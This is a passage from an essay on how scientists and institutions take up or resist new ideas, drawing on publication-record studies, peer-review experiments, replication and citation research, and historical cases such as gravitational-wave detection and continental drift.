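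The American cities knew which changes had worked and still dropped most of them. Better evidence would not have made it anyone's job to send a new letter, or reassured a doctor unwilling to be the first in her hospital to try something. Some doctors in the 1990s knew that a bacterium caused ulcers but kept prescribing acid blockers. The trial results suggest that adding a test for the bacterium to the form these doctors already filled in would have done more to change this than another brochure.

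Nearly all the practices in the trials with officials were cheap and uncontroversial, so the trials provide little evidence about whether people would adopt measures that cost a great deal or threaten someone's interests, as some safety practices would for an AI company. Expense and opposition would be further obstacles, and a session with a printed summary is unlikely to remove either.

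## Publication records: how scientists take up or resist new ideas

Officials and doctors in the trials were asked to change a letter or a habit. Accepting a new theory can be harder for a scientist, because it may make much of her life's work obsolete. The physicist Max Planck doubted that many people would accept such a change. He wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth triumphs "because its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" with it.

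Planck's principle implies that older scientists accept new ideas more slowly than younger ones, and that a field changes when the people who lead it are gone. Researchers can test both claims with publication records, which show what each scientist wrote about, with whom, and which earlier work they cited.

### Age and new ideas

Age seems to have mattered little in the kind of scientific revolution that Planck probably had in mind. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, report that tests of the claim about age have given it little support, including a 1978 study by David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond of how scientists received Darwin's theory of evolution. According to Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, senior geologists accepted plate tectonics faster than their juniors did, perhaps because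 they had broader experience or less to fear for their careers. But the new theory was right in both cases, so neither can show whether older scientists are better or worse at rejecting new theories that are wrong.

The effect of age is clearer in studies of everyday publishing. Cui, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, followed 1.1 million scholars who had published for at least twenty years. Over a forty-year career, the average age of the works they cited rose from eight to twelve years. The scholars also became more likely to criticise other people's work, and they criticised younger scholars more often than chance would predict. However, the software that classified the citations counted all comparisons and contrasts as criticism, even neutral ones.

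Scientists who cite older work are not necessarily resisting new work. The mathematicians in the study cited the oldest literature, and the age of their references rose fastest, probably because old proofs remain valid. The decline may also start later than the study suggests. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) found that professors cited increasingly recent work until they were 40 and increasingly old work after that.

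*Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation* (Cui, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that as scientists aged, they became more likely to connect ideas that nobody had connected before, but less likely to produce "disruptive" work that replaces established ideas. The data cover more than 12.5 million scientists, according to Chemistry World's *Scientists produce more novel but less disruptive work as they age*. Newspapers reported the claim widely.

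The measure of disruption looks at how later papers cite a paper and its sources. Let i be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of the works in its reference list, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite only works in the list. Then

disruption = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

The idea is that a paper has replaced earlier work if later authors cite the paper but not the work that came before it. But suppose only three later papers count towards the score, and two cite the paper without its sources while one cites both. The score is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, which counts as disruptive even though so little influence wouldn't make the paper a breakthrough.

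In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) give that example and then apply the index to whole countries, using Cui and colleagues' data. By this measure, the most disruptive countries are Iraq and Nigeria, where more than 55 percent of papers have a positive score. China's figure is 27 percent, even though the average scientist in each of the three countries has been publishing for five to six years. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that researchers in small or poorly funded systems simply cite differently, for instance by replacing internationally known references with local ones.

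They also reject Cui and colleagues' argument that American scientists cited older literature than British scientists because the United States stopped requiring older academics to retire in 1994. The difference in the average age of references was statistically significant in only two years, 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. That average had been rising in both countries since long before 1994. In the Web of Science, a large citation database, the two countries' averages for 1995 to 2024 are 9.9 and 10 years.

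These objections undermine the index as a measure of breakthroughs and leave little of the case for making professors retire, but they do not affect the finding that scientists' citing habits change over a career. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) tried several other indices and found that most also decline with career length, but all of them use citations, so much the same objection applies. Age itself may also not be the cause of the decline. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) found that innovation declined with age among scientists who stayed in one specialism, but not among those who kept exploring other fields.

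### What a citation leaves out

Larrègue and Gingras complain more broadly that nobody has a good theory of why scientists cite what they do. An author may cite a paper because she used its method, because she wants to refute it, or because a familiar name makes her own argument more persuasive. The citation looks the same in each case, and doesn't show whether she believes the paper's conclusion or even read it.

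Citations also miss some of the most important kinds of acceptance. A chemist who uses the periodic table does not cite Mendeleev, because every chemist now knows the idea. A doctor who reads a paper and changes what she prescribes may never publish anything. Someone who reads the same paper and rejects it will probably leave no trace either, so in the record she looks the same as someone who never heard of it.

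Citations and publications are better evidence of what scientists pay attention to and choose to work on. Those choices matter because, as in Zollman's model, a community cannot learn much about an idea that nobody works on.

### When an eminent scientist dies

Azoulay and colleagues tested the other half of Planck's principle, the claim that a field changes when its leaders are gone. From a list of 12,935 leading American life scientists, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61. These deaths come close to a natural experiment because their timing usually has little to do with the state of the scientist's field.

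To define that field, they took each paper from the last five years of the scientist's life on which she was the last author, the position given to the head of the laboratory in the life sciences. A program run by the US National Library of Medicine then found other papers on the same subject by comparing keywords, titles and abstracts, without using citations or collaborations. The resulting subfields were narrow; for example, a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores, from the laboratory of the biologist Ira Herskowitz, had 72 related papers.

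Interest in a narrow topic rises and falls whether or not anyone dies, so Azoulay and colleagues needed a comparison for each subfield. For every paper by a star who died, they looked for papers in the same journal and year by stars who lived. The two stars had to be within five years of each other in age, and the two papers had to have similar numbers of authors and citations. One match for the yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C by Alan Perelson, also published in *Science* in 1998. The matching produced 3,076 subfields that lost a star and 31,142 that did not. Before the deaths, publishing had followed similar trends in the two groups.

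After a star scientist died, the star's former co-authors published 20.7 percent fewer papers relative to the comparison subfields, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Co-authors had written about 11 percent of the papers, so these changes imply a small overall rise. The direct estimate of that rise is 5.2 percent, which could be due to chance.

The increase is also relative, since publishing in both groups of subfields was usually past its peak by then. For example, if papers by people outside the star's circle would have fallen from 100 a year to 80 had she lived, they fell to about 87 after her death.

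Most of the additional papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. These papers addressed the subfield's main questions but drew on more recent research from elsewhere, and most did not cite the star. The increase was largest among papers that became very highly cited, while the number of little-cited papers stayed the same or fell slightly.

Azoulay and colleagues then asked what had kept these outsiders away. The outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure, since the increase came mainly in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star. The stars do not seem to have kept them out by blocking their grants and papers, because in the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, and only three had edited journals.

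A scientist's co-authors could still keep outsiders out of her subfield after she died. Fewer outsiders entered when her co-authors sat on grant panels, wrote many editorials (a sign that they edited journals) or held much of the subfield's funding. Fewer also entered subfields whose members mostly worked with each other or agreed closely on questions and methods. Not all of these differences were statistically significant, and none of these conditions was randomly assigned, so the differences are only clues to what keeps outsiders away.

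The results support Planck's point about the influence of leading scientists more than his point about age. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and the effect of losing an older star was small and uncertain. Unlike the new truths Planck described, the newcomers' work did not overturn the subfield's accepted theories. The newcomers also published no more in total than before, so some of their added papers in the subfield replaced papers they would have published in others.

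It is therefore unclear whether science gained. The working paper's abstract concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". The published abstract omits this, and the paper draws no policy conclusions because a leader who keeps people working on shared problems may be useful when a field is young.

### Sticking with old work during a revolution

Sometimes a field changes while its leaders are still active. In 2012 a program called AlexNet easily beat its rivals at recognising objects in photographs. It used deep learning, which trains large, many-layered networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data. Most machine learning researchers had thought such networks impractical, but within a few years the networks had displaced many of the statistical methods those researchers had built their careers on.

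Bao and colleagues followed 5,359 researchers who had published at either of the field's two main conferences between 2003 and 2012. For each year up to 2022, they used software to score, from 0 to 100, how similar the text of a researcher's new conference papers was to that of her earlier ones. They call this score persistence. They measured a paper's impact by ranking its citations against those of other papers from the same conference and year.

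After 2012, a persistence score 10 points higher was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year but a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower. Before then, persistence had made no clear difference to citations. The citation penalty was close to zero until 2015 and reached almost 3 percentile points by 2022, so a researcher who looked at her citations in 2014 would have seen little reason to change course.

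Part of the penalty reflects the declining popularity of persistent researchers' topics. But about four fifths of the penalty remained when Bao and colleagues compared papers on the same topic in the same year.

Researchers were slowest to move away from their earlier work when they had been productive. One extra paper in the previous year was associated with a persistence score about 3 points higher. Researchers who worked in large teams or with long-standing collaborators also persisted more. Being highly cited hardly mattered, as a citation rank 10 points higher in the previous year was associated with a persistence score only 0.15 points higher. Bao and colleagues describe previously successful scientists as slow to adapt, which fits productive scientists better than highly cited ones.

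These estimates compare each researcher with herself in other years, so they are better evidence of when people stick to their earlier work than of which people do. To compare different people, Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers who had similar records before 2013 but differed in persistence afterwards. The more persistent researchers published 0.84 more papers a year. Their citation rank was about one point lower, but that difference could easily be chance, so the evidence that persistence reduced impact is weaker than the evidence that it increased output.

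Planck's account does not fit this case well. Bao and colleagues found that researchers' output rose as their careers went on, and they found no strong evidence that impact fell. The more persistent researchers need not have been stubborn or blind to the evidence. Learning new methods takes time, and a researcher whose employer counts papers may do better to keep doing the kind of work she knows. Most researchers compromised, scoring between 25 and 50.

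Persistence can also help a field. Deep learning succeeded partly because a few people kept working on it for decades while most of their colleagues thought it impractical, much as du Toit had kept working on continental drift.

Senior scientists can also pick up new methods from younger ones. *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research* (Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, 2023) compared scientists in many fields who began using AI with similar scientists who did not. Scientists were more likely to start if they had previously worked with computer scientists, AI users or people at the start of their careers. Access to powerful computers mattered in only a few fields, such as chemistry and medicine. Scientists who like trying new things may also seek out such colleagues, so the comparison does not prove that these contacts led them to use AI. But it suggests that younger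 scientists can change how older ones work without first replacing them.

### Ideas that move with people

A university department can acquire a new idea by hiring someone who already works on it. In *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018) looked for cases of this in all 205 PhD-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada. They searched the titles of 200,476 papers by 2,583 professors for five topics, including deep learning and quantum computing, and identified the first person in each department to publish on each topic.

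In 88 of the 241 cases (37 percent) where a topic reached a department, a newly hired professor brought it. In the rest, someone already in the department took it up, so departments usually did not have to wait for new people.

Some new professors will happen to be the first in their department to publish on a topic even if hiring does nothing to spread ideas. To estimate how often this happens, Morgan and colleagues randomly shuffled the paper titles and repeated the count. For four of the topics, hiring accounted for 32 to 48 percent of the real cases and 20 to 23 percent of the shuffled ones. For deep learning, the figures were 35 and 34 percent, so hiring made no detectable difference. Deep learning may have become so popular that people learned about it in many other ways.

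Eighteen of the 205 departments had trained half of all the professors, and only 9 to 14 percent of new professors move to a more prestigious university than the one that trained them. Ideas that travel with people will therefore mostly move down the ranking. In 81 percent of the cases in which a new professor brought the topic, she had moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one, but given this hiring pattern, that figure is not strong evidence of a large advantage for ideas from elite departments.

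Morgan and colleagues simulated how ideas spread between departments through hiring. In their model, a department that takes up an idea has one chance to pass it on to each department that has hired its graduates, and better ideas are more likely to be passed on. Ideas from prestigious departments spread further. The difference was greatest for weak ideas, since strong ones spread widely from almost anywhere. Letting ideas also jump to departments with no hiring connection helped the least prestigious departments only modestly.

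The simulations also suggest how much better an idea from a less prestigious department has to be. Rank the departments and divide them into tenths, with d = 0.1 for the top tenth, 0.2 for the next, and so on. Two ideas will spread about equally far if they have the same value of

p / −log(1 − d)

For the top tenth, −log(1 − d) is about 0.105, and for the fifth tenth it is about 0.693. To match an idea from the top tenth, an idea from a mid-ranked department must therefore be more than six times as likely to be passed on. If the top-tenth idea has a 10 percent chance of crossing each link, the other needs a chance of about 66 percent.

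This result partly follows from the definitions. Morgan and colleagues define prestige by how well a department places its graduates as professors elsewhere, so prestigious departments tend to have more links that can spread an idea. The model also treats an idea's quality as unrelated to where it comes from, but if better-funded departments produce better ideas, part of their success is deserved. However, the model leaves out readers who think more highly of a paper because of the university named on it, which would increase prestigious departments' advantage. The real data show that hiring can spread ideas, but not how far an equally good idea would have spread from somewhere else.

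### A glance at an abstract

People also come across new ideas by accident. Before a journal publishes a paper, its editor asks other scientists to review it, mainly to filter out bad work. The invitation email usually contains the title, abstract and authors' names, and most recipients do not write a review. In *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked whether seeing this information affects what recipients later cite, using records of 551,000 invitations from a leading medical journal between 2012 and 2022.

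Wang and colleagues compared two groups of people who were invited to review a paper but did not review it. People declined about 247,000 invitations by clicking a link, so they had probably seen the abstract. Another 204,000 invitations got no response. Before the invitation, the two groups had cited the author at nearly the same rate. The study left out people who accepted because they already cited the author more often, which would have made the comparison misleading.

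Afterwards, those who had clicked cited the author's work 14 percent more often than those who had not responded. The difference was 12 percent after adjusting for seniority, earlier contact with the author and ties to the journal, and only 7 percent under a method that allows for the invitations' different dates.

Even a 14 percent difference is tiny in absolute terms, at 0.0021 citations, because people rarely cite a particular stranger. Wang and colleagues describe this as a yearly figure, but their supplement defines it as an average per paper published that year. By that definition, it amounts to one extra citation in about every 480 papers. They argue that the effect matters because journals send out millions of invitations every year.

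The scientists who clicked may also have been moving closer to the journal's subject anyway, since they had already published more papers in it and cited it more often. To deal with this, Wang and colleagues used the day each invitation went out. Scientists are less likely to respond at weekends, and the day should have nothing to do with their interests.

Suppose that 55 percent of people invited on weekdays click to decline, compared with 45 percent of those invited at weekends, and that the weekday group later cites the authors 0.002 times more on average. If the day matters only because it affects who sees the abstract, the extra 10 percent of people must account for the whole difference. Seeing the abstract therefore raised their citations by an average of 0.002/0.1, or 0.02.

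This method gives an effect of 0.0288, or 0.0213 after adjustments, at least ten times the main estimate. Wang and colleagues conclude that their main comparison understates the effect. But people who did not respond went on to cite the authors only about 0.015 times on average, so even the lower figure would mean that a glance at an abstract more than doubles a scientist's citations to its author, which is hard to believe. Editors who work at weekends may handle different papers or invite different people, and the method would multiply any small difference of this kind, as it multiplies 0.002 by ten in the example. The weekend comparison is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

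A later citation does not show that the abstract persuaded anyone, because the abstract may only have made the author's name familiar. Some invitations were also for papers that the journal later rejected, and the invitations went out before any reviewer had checked the work.

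## Publication records: whether what spreads is reliable and varied

Both true and false findings can spread through citations. To learn whether true findings spread more widely in the literature, researchers need an independent sign of which findings are true. One such sign is replication, in which other scientists repeat a study to see whether they get the same result.

### Citing studies that failed to replicate

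Three large projects repeated experiments from leading journals and found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 39 percent of the psychology experiments, 61 percent of 18 economics experiments, and 62 percent of 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared citations to 80 of these studies. By the end of 2019, the studies that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap remained after the projects published the failures, and only 12 percent of later citations to the failed studies mentioned the failure to replicate.

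Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting. Their evidence is that specialists who bet on the replications beforehand predicted the outcomes well, yet journals had published the doubtful studies. But surprising results are less likely to be true and more likely to attract attention, so studies that fail to replicate could be cited more even if reviewers held every paper to the same standard.

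The number 153 spread in a distorted form. The paper describes replicable studies as "cited 153 times less", meaning 153 fewer citations. UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, repeated the ambiguous wording, and the science magazine Horizons reported that non-replicable papers were cited over 150 times more often.

In the blog post *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), Carol Ting and the statistician Andrew Gelman object to calling a study non-replicable because one repeat missed a threshold of significance. A single repeat can miss a real effect. But random errors of this kind would usually hide a difference in citations between replicable and non-replicable studies rather than create one. A more serious weakness is that the citation gap depends on which studies are counted. In the psychology project alone, it was small and not statistically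 significant. The evidence gives no sign that replicable findings are cited more, but it is too limited to show that non-replicable findings generally are.

Coupé and Reed (2021), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, tested whether a failed replication reduces a study's later citations. They started from 204 economics studies, 111 of which had failed to replicate, and compared them with papers from the same year and field that had similar citation histories. They found no citation penalty, though good matches were easier to find for obscure papers, so the result is weaker evidence about famous ones. Retraction, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper, has a much larger effect. Coupé and Reed cite an estimate that retracted biomedical papers lose 65 percent of their yearly citations, but journals retract few of the studies that would fail to replicate. In Smaldino and McElreath's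 simulation, careless methods spread despite a heavy penalty for failed replications, and in economics the citation penalty seems to be about zero.

### How a weak claim became accepted

Citations can also make the evidence for a claim look stronger than it is. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced this effect by mapping how 242 papers cited each other. The papers all discussed the claim that muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres.

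He compared the citations of ten papers with experimental data. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and none of them counted the affected fibres. The other six weakened it. Three of these, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical tissue sample contains thousands. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to the ten.

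Review articles then multiplied the support. If a review cites the four supportive papers and 50 later papers cite the review, readers can follow 200 chains of citations back to the data, but they all end at the same four papers. In the real network, the number of supportive chains grew 777-fold between 1996 and 2007, to 220,553, while the critical papers had 28. Four reviews by a single research group were part of 95 percent of all the chains.

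Some authors also misstated the findings they cited. One paper had found none of the protein or its precursor in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation. A suggestion that protein deposits "may represent early changes" became a statement that they came first. Greenberg found selective citing or invented support in eight of nine funded grant proposals he obtained from the National Institutes of Health.

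He suggests the claim may have spread as an information cascade. Public evidence can break a cascade, but no review mentioned the contrary findings, so many researchers may never have seen them. Nobody published a rebuttal either, which makes it harder to argue that the field had examined and rejected the findings.

Greenberg studied one claim, which he chose himself, and did not test whether it was true. He also had to judge whether each citation supported the claim, though a colleague checked 17 percent of the papers. The case shows how selective citing can give a claim authority, but not how often this happens.

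### Who confirms a finding

All four supportive papers in Greenberg's network came from one laboratory. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, tested whether that matters. They compared a large set of automated experiments with 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a human gene. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments showed a change in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

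Where the automated experiments gave a consistent answer, claims that mostly had a single supporting paper replicated 19 percent more often than chance, and claims with about seven replicated 45.5 percent more often than chance. Repeatedly confirmed claims therefore tend to be more reliable, but 89 percent of the claims had only one supporting paper.

Danchev and colleagues also studied 2,493 claims with several supporting papers and found that claims from centralised communities were less likely to replicate. They called a community centralised if a few authors had written many of the papers on a claim. The odds of replication for the most centralised communities were 0.36 times those for the least centralised. For example, if a claim from the least centralised community had an 80 percent chance of replicating, a claim from the most centralised would have a 59 percent chance. A widely supported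 claim that only a centralised community had studied was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

The likely reason is that teams with members in common tend to use the same methods and read the same earlier work, so they repeat each other's errors. The same lack of independence weakens Condorcet's theorem. Papers with shared authors reported the same direction for an effect 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent for papers by separate teams.

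But nobody assigned teams to claims at random. Outside laboratories may prefer to work on strong effects that are easy to reproduce, in which case their involvement would be a sign of reliability rather than a cause of it. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied between experimental conditions, which only partly solves this problem. Either way, a reader can reasonably place more trust in a claim that several separate teams have confirmed.

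### Two committees, one paper

Before a paper can gather citations, reviewers have to accept it. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice measured how far acceptance depends on who the reviewers are. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report the larger experiment, from 2021. The organisers picked a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees, which did not know about the test. The decisions on 882 papers were as follows:

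| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected, or authors withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected, or authors withdrew | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed about 203 papers, or 23 percent. Each accepted about 22.7 percent of the papers, so random choices would have led them to disagree about 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35 percent. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, compared with the 77 percent expected from random choices.

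The committees agreed least about which papers were outstanding. One picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists, barely more than expected by chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues infer that decisions would become more arbitrary if the conference were more selective, but not noticeably more arbitrary if it accepted about a third of submissions.

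*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the first experiment, which Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran when they chaired the conference in 2014. Two committees reviewed the same 170 or so papers, out of 1,678 submissions, and disagreed on 26 percent of them. By 2021 submissions had grown more than fivefold and decisions were not clearly less consistent, though the 2014 sample was too small to rule out a modest change.

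Consistent reviews can still be inaccurate, since two committees that share a mistaken assumption will both reject a paper that challenges it. Some inconsistency may even help keep an unpopular approach alive, because a paper that one set of reviewers rejects may be accepted by the next. Inconsistency does harm when employers treat acceptance at a single conference as a precise measure of quality, since for many papers acceptance is partly luck.

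### Accepting a study before its results

If reviewers favour interesting results, a journal can ask them to judge a study before its results are known. In a registered report, researchers submit their question and methods before they collect data. The journal reviews the plan and, if it accepts, agrees to publish the study whatever the result.

Studies that reviewers assess without seeing the results report far fewer positive findings. Wikipedia's *Replication crisis* cites an early analysis in which 61 percent of such studies had null results, meaning no sign of the expected effect, compared with an estimated 5 to 20 percent in earlier research. In psychology, according to Better Science Project's *Diversify the Scientific Publishing Model*, 44 percent of studies registered in advance had positive results, compared with 96 percent of standard reports.

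Researchers choose whether to register a study, and they may do so more often for risky ideas or for replications, so the format may not account for the whole difference. But 96 percent is implausible even without a comparison. Suppose half of the hypotheses that psychologists test are true, and that their studies detect 80 percent of true effects and wrongly find 5 percent of false ones. The share of positive results should then be

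0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425

which is close to the figure for registered studies. Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80 percent of the results would be positive. Many null results must therefore be missing from the ordinary literature, or researchers must have reanalysed their data until something positive appeared.

Registered reports reduce both problems, but only until publication. A published null result can still go uncited, as the critical papers on beta amyloid did.

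### AI tools and the range of topics

A literature can also be reliable but narrow, and AI tools may affect how narrow it is. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, including biology, physics and medicine. They trained a language model to tell from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75 percent. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

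Much of this difference probably reflects who uses AI. Ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories may be more likely both to try new tools and to publish a lot. Hao and colleagues also count anyone with an AI paper as a user, which favors scientists who publish more. If every paper had the same 0.75 percent chance of involving AI, a scientist with 50 papers would have a 31 percent chance of counting as a user, compared with 1.5 percent for a scientist with two. AI users would then look more productive even if AI had no effect.

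Hao and colleagues tried to allow for such differences by matching scientists who first used AI in their third year with others who had done equally well until then but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users published 9.6 percent more papers a year and received 24 percent more citations. These advantages are much smaller than the headline figures, and they may still be too large, because scientists who publish little are more likely to go ten years without an AI paper. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

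To measure the range of topics, they used another language model to turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers. The list works like a set of map coordinates, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, and found the centre of each group by averaging its coordinates. They called the distance from the centre to the farthest paper the group's "knowledge extent":

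knowledge extent = largest distance between any paper and the centre

They repeated this 1,000 times for each field. The median extent was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers, and it was smaller in all six sciences.

A single unusual paper can change the measure a lot. If four papers lie along a line at 0, 2, 4 and 10, their centre is 4 and their extent is 6. Moving the last paper to 6 shifts the centre to 3 and halves the extent to 3. Hao and colleagues also measured how evenly papers were spread across topics, which does not depend on one outlier, and again found AI papers more concentrated. Part of the concentration may come from wording, because a language model will represent abstracts that all mention neural networks as more similar even if their subjects differ.

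Hao and colleagues compare AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI, so their claim that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics that science studies goes further than their measurement. If scientists write AI papers in addition to their other work, the total range need not shrink. It shrinks only if AI draws people away from topics that nobody else takes up.

Hao and colleagues think AI draws people towards topics with plenty of data. Across topics, the correlation between the use of AI and the abundance of data rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 from 2023. But they measured abundance by how often papers mentioned words such as "data" and "dataset", which AI papers are likely to do whatever their topic.

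They also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited each other 22 percent less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They interpret this as a sign that many researchers work on the same popular problems without building on each other's work. Alternatively, researchers in different fields may have been borrowing the same method and had little reason to cite each other. The papers that cited a given AI paper did cover a slightly wider range of subjects, which fits this explanation.

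*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) also found concentration, using a different measure. It analysed 227 million works from all areas of scholarship and separated those that used AI as a research method from those that only mentioned it. Work that used AI covered fewer topics and received more citations, but journals also retracted it more often, except in some physical sciences and engineering. Both studies used the OpenAlex database, so they are not fully independent.

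Individual papers that use AI can still be original. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI tended to be more novel and more cited, though this depended on how the researchers used it. Research as a whole could still narrow, because papers can each combine ideas in a new way and still crowd into the same few areas, much as simulated teams did when they all took advice from one AI.

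The effect may also change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI of limited ability makes familiar topics easier to study, so scientists stay with them, while sufficiently capable AI encourages them to explore new ones. Most of the AI papers that Hao and colleagues could study over long periods used older methods, such as image classification. They found the same narrowing in papers published since 2023, but those papers cover only the first years of generative AI.

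## Case histories: how disputes end and who decides

Publication records suggest that senior geologists accepted plate tectonics faster than their juniors, but they don't show what convinced the geologists. A historian who reads the letters, referees' reports and conference transcripts can often find out which evidence persuaded particular people and which they ignored.

Historians usually choose their cases after the outcome is known, as with the ulcer story. Suppose scientists reject 100 new claims, 5 of which are true. Historians write about 4 of the true claims, because a vindicated outcast makes a good story, and only 5 of the 95 false ones. Nearly half of the histories (4 of 9) then describe a wrongful rejection, although only 5 percent of the rejections were wrong. Hindsight also makes the losing side's reasons look like excuses.

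### When nobody knows whether the detector works

The sociologist Harry Collins avoided part of this problem by studying disputes that were still open. In the 1970s he interviewed physicists who were looking for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time that Einstein's theory predicts. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland reported in 1969 that he had detected them with large aluminium bars. Other groups built similar detectors and mostly found nothing.

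Those groups had refuted Weber only if their detectors worked. A working detector registers waves if there are any strong enough to find, and otherwise registers nothing. But the physicists disagreed about whether there were any. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. It does not arise when people have another way to recognise success. Collins had also studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published articles alone, without help from someone who had built one, but they all knew when a laser worked, because its beam could vaporise concrete.

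Collins argued that a small group, which he called the core set, settles such disputes. Its members do the relevant experiments or theoretical work themselves. Other scientists learn the verdict from them, but usually don't learn of the doubts. In Weber's case, opinion hardened against his results around 1975, after the IBM physicist Richard Garwin publicly attacked them. Collins did not think the data alone compelled this verdict.

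The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that Weber's critics had found specific faults. For example, Weber had reported simultaneous signals in his own detector and one in Rochester, but the two laboratories had recorded the time in different zones, so the signals were about four hours apart. Critics had also sent artificial pulses into their own detectors to show how sensitive the detectors were. Collins objected that this is a fair test only if real waves affect the bars as the pulses do. Franklin's argument seems stronger, because critics could find the time-zone error without knowing whether gravitational waves exist. In 2015 a far more sensitive detector found gravitational waves, which were much too weak for Weber's bars to detect.

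### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and some rock formations continue from one to the other. Both continents have fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile that could hardly have swum the Atlantic. Ancient glaciers also left marks in India and other places that are now hot.

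Most geologists rejected the idea that continents move. They accepted the fossil evidence but thought that animals had crossed on land bridges that later sank. Wegener suggested that tides and the earth's rotation moved the continents, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also relied on measurements that had Greenland moving west by tens of metres a year, about a thousand times the true speed of about two centimetres a year.

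The historian Naomi Oreskes, in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), doubts that geologists rejected drift because it lacked a mechanism. By the end of the 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed that slow currents of hot rock carry the continents, which is close to the modern view. Geologists had also accepted ice ages without agreeing on what caused them. Oreskes argues that American geologists objected to Wegener's method, because he seemed to be collecting facts for a theory he had already chosen. Drift also conflicted with assumptions they used in their own studies of the earth's crust. Longino's point about background assumptions applies here, since critics who shared these assumptions had little reason to question them.

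New kinds of evidence changed geologists' minds. Some rocks preserve the direction of the earth's magnetic field at the time they formed, and in the 1950s British researchers found that European and North American rocks gave different past positions for the magnetic pole. Movement of the continents could explain the difference, but many geologists distrusted the measurements. The American geologist Harry Hess then suggested that new seafloor forms at ridges in the middle of the oceans and spreads outwards.

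In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews worked out a consequence of this idea that sceptics could check. The earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so spreading seafloor should carry stripes of alternating magnetism, with the same pattern on both sides of a ridge. If the floor moves 2 centimetres a year, rock that formed at the last full reversal, about 780,000 years ago, should now lie

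0.02 × 780,000 = 15,600 metres

from the ridge on either side. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected his paper.

In 1966 researchers at the Lamont Geological Observatory in New York, where continental drift had few supporters, examined a magnetic record that the ship *Eltanin* had made across a ridge in the South Pacific. The magnetic stripes on one side of the ridge mirrored those on the other, and their widths matched the dates of magnetic field reversals that other scientists had worked out from volcanic rocks on land. The next year Lynn Sykes, also at Lamont, showed that earthquakes along the ridges slipped in the direction that seafloor spreading predicted and the older view ruled out. Most geologists accepted within a few years that continents move, though they still disagreed about the cause. They avoided the experimenters'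 regress because they could judge the ship's instruments and the dating of the volcanic rocks without first deciding whether continents move.

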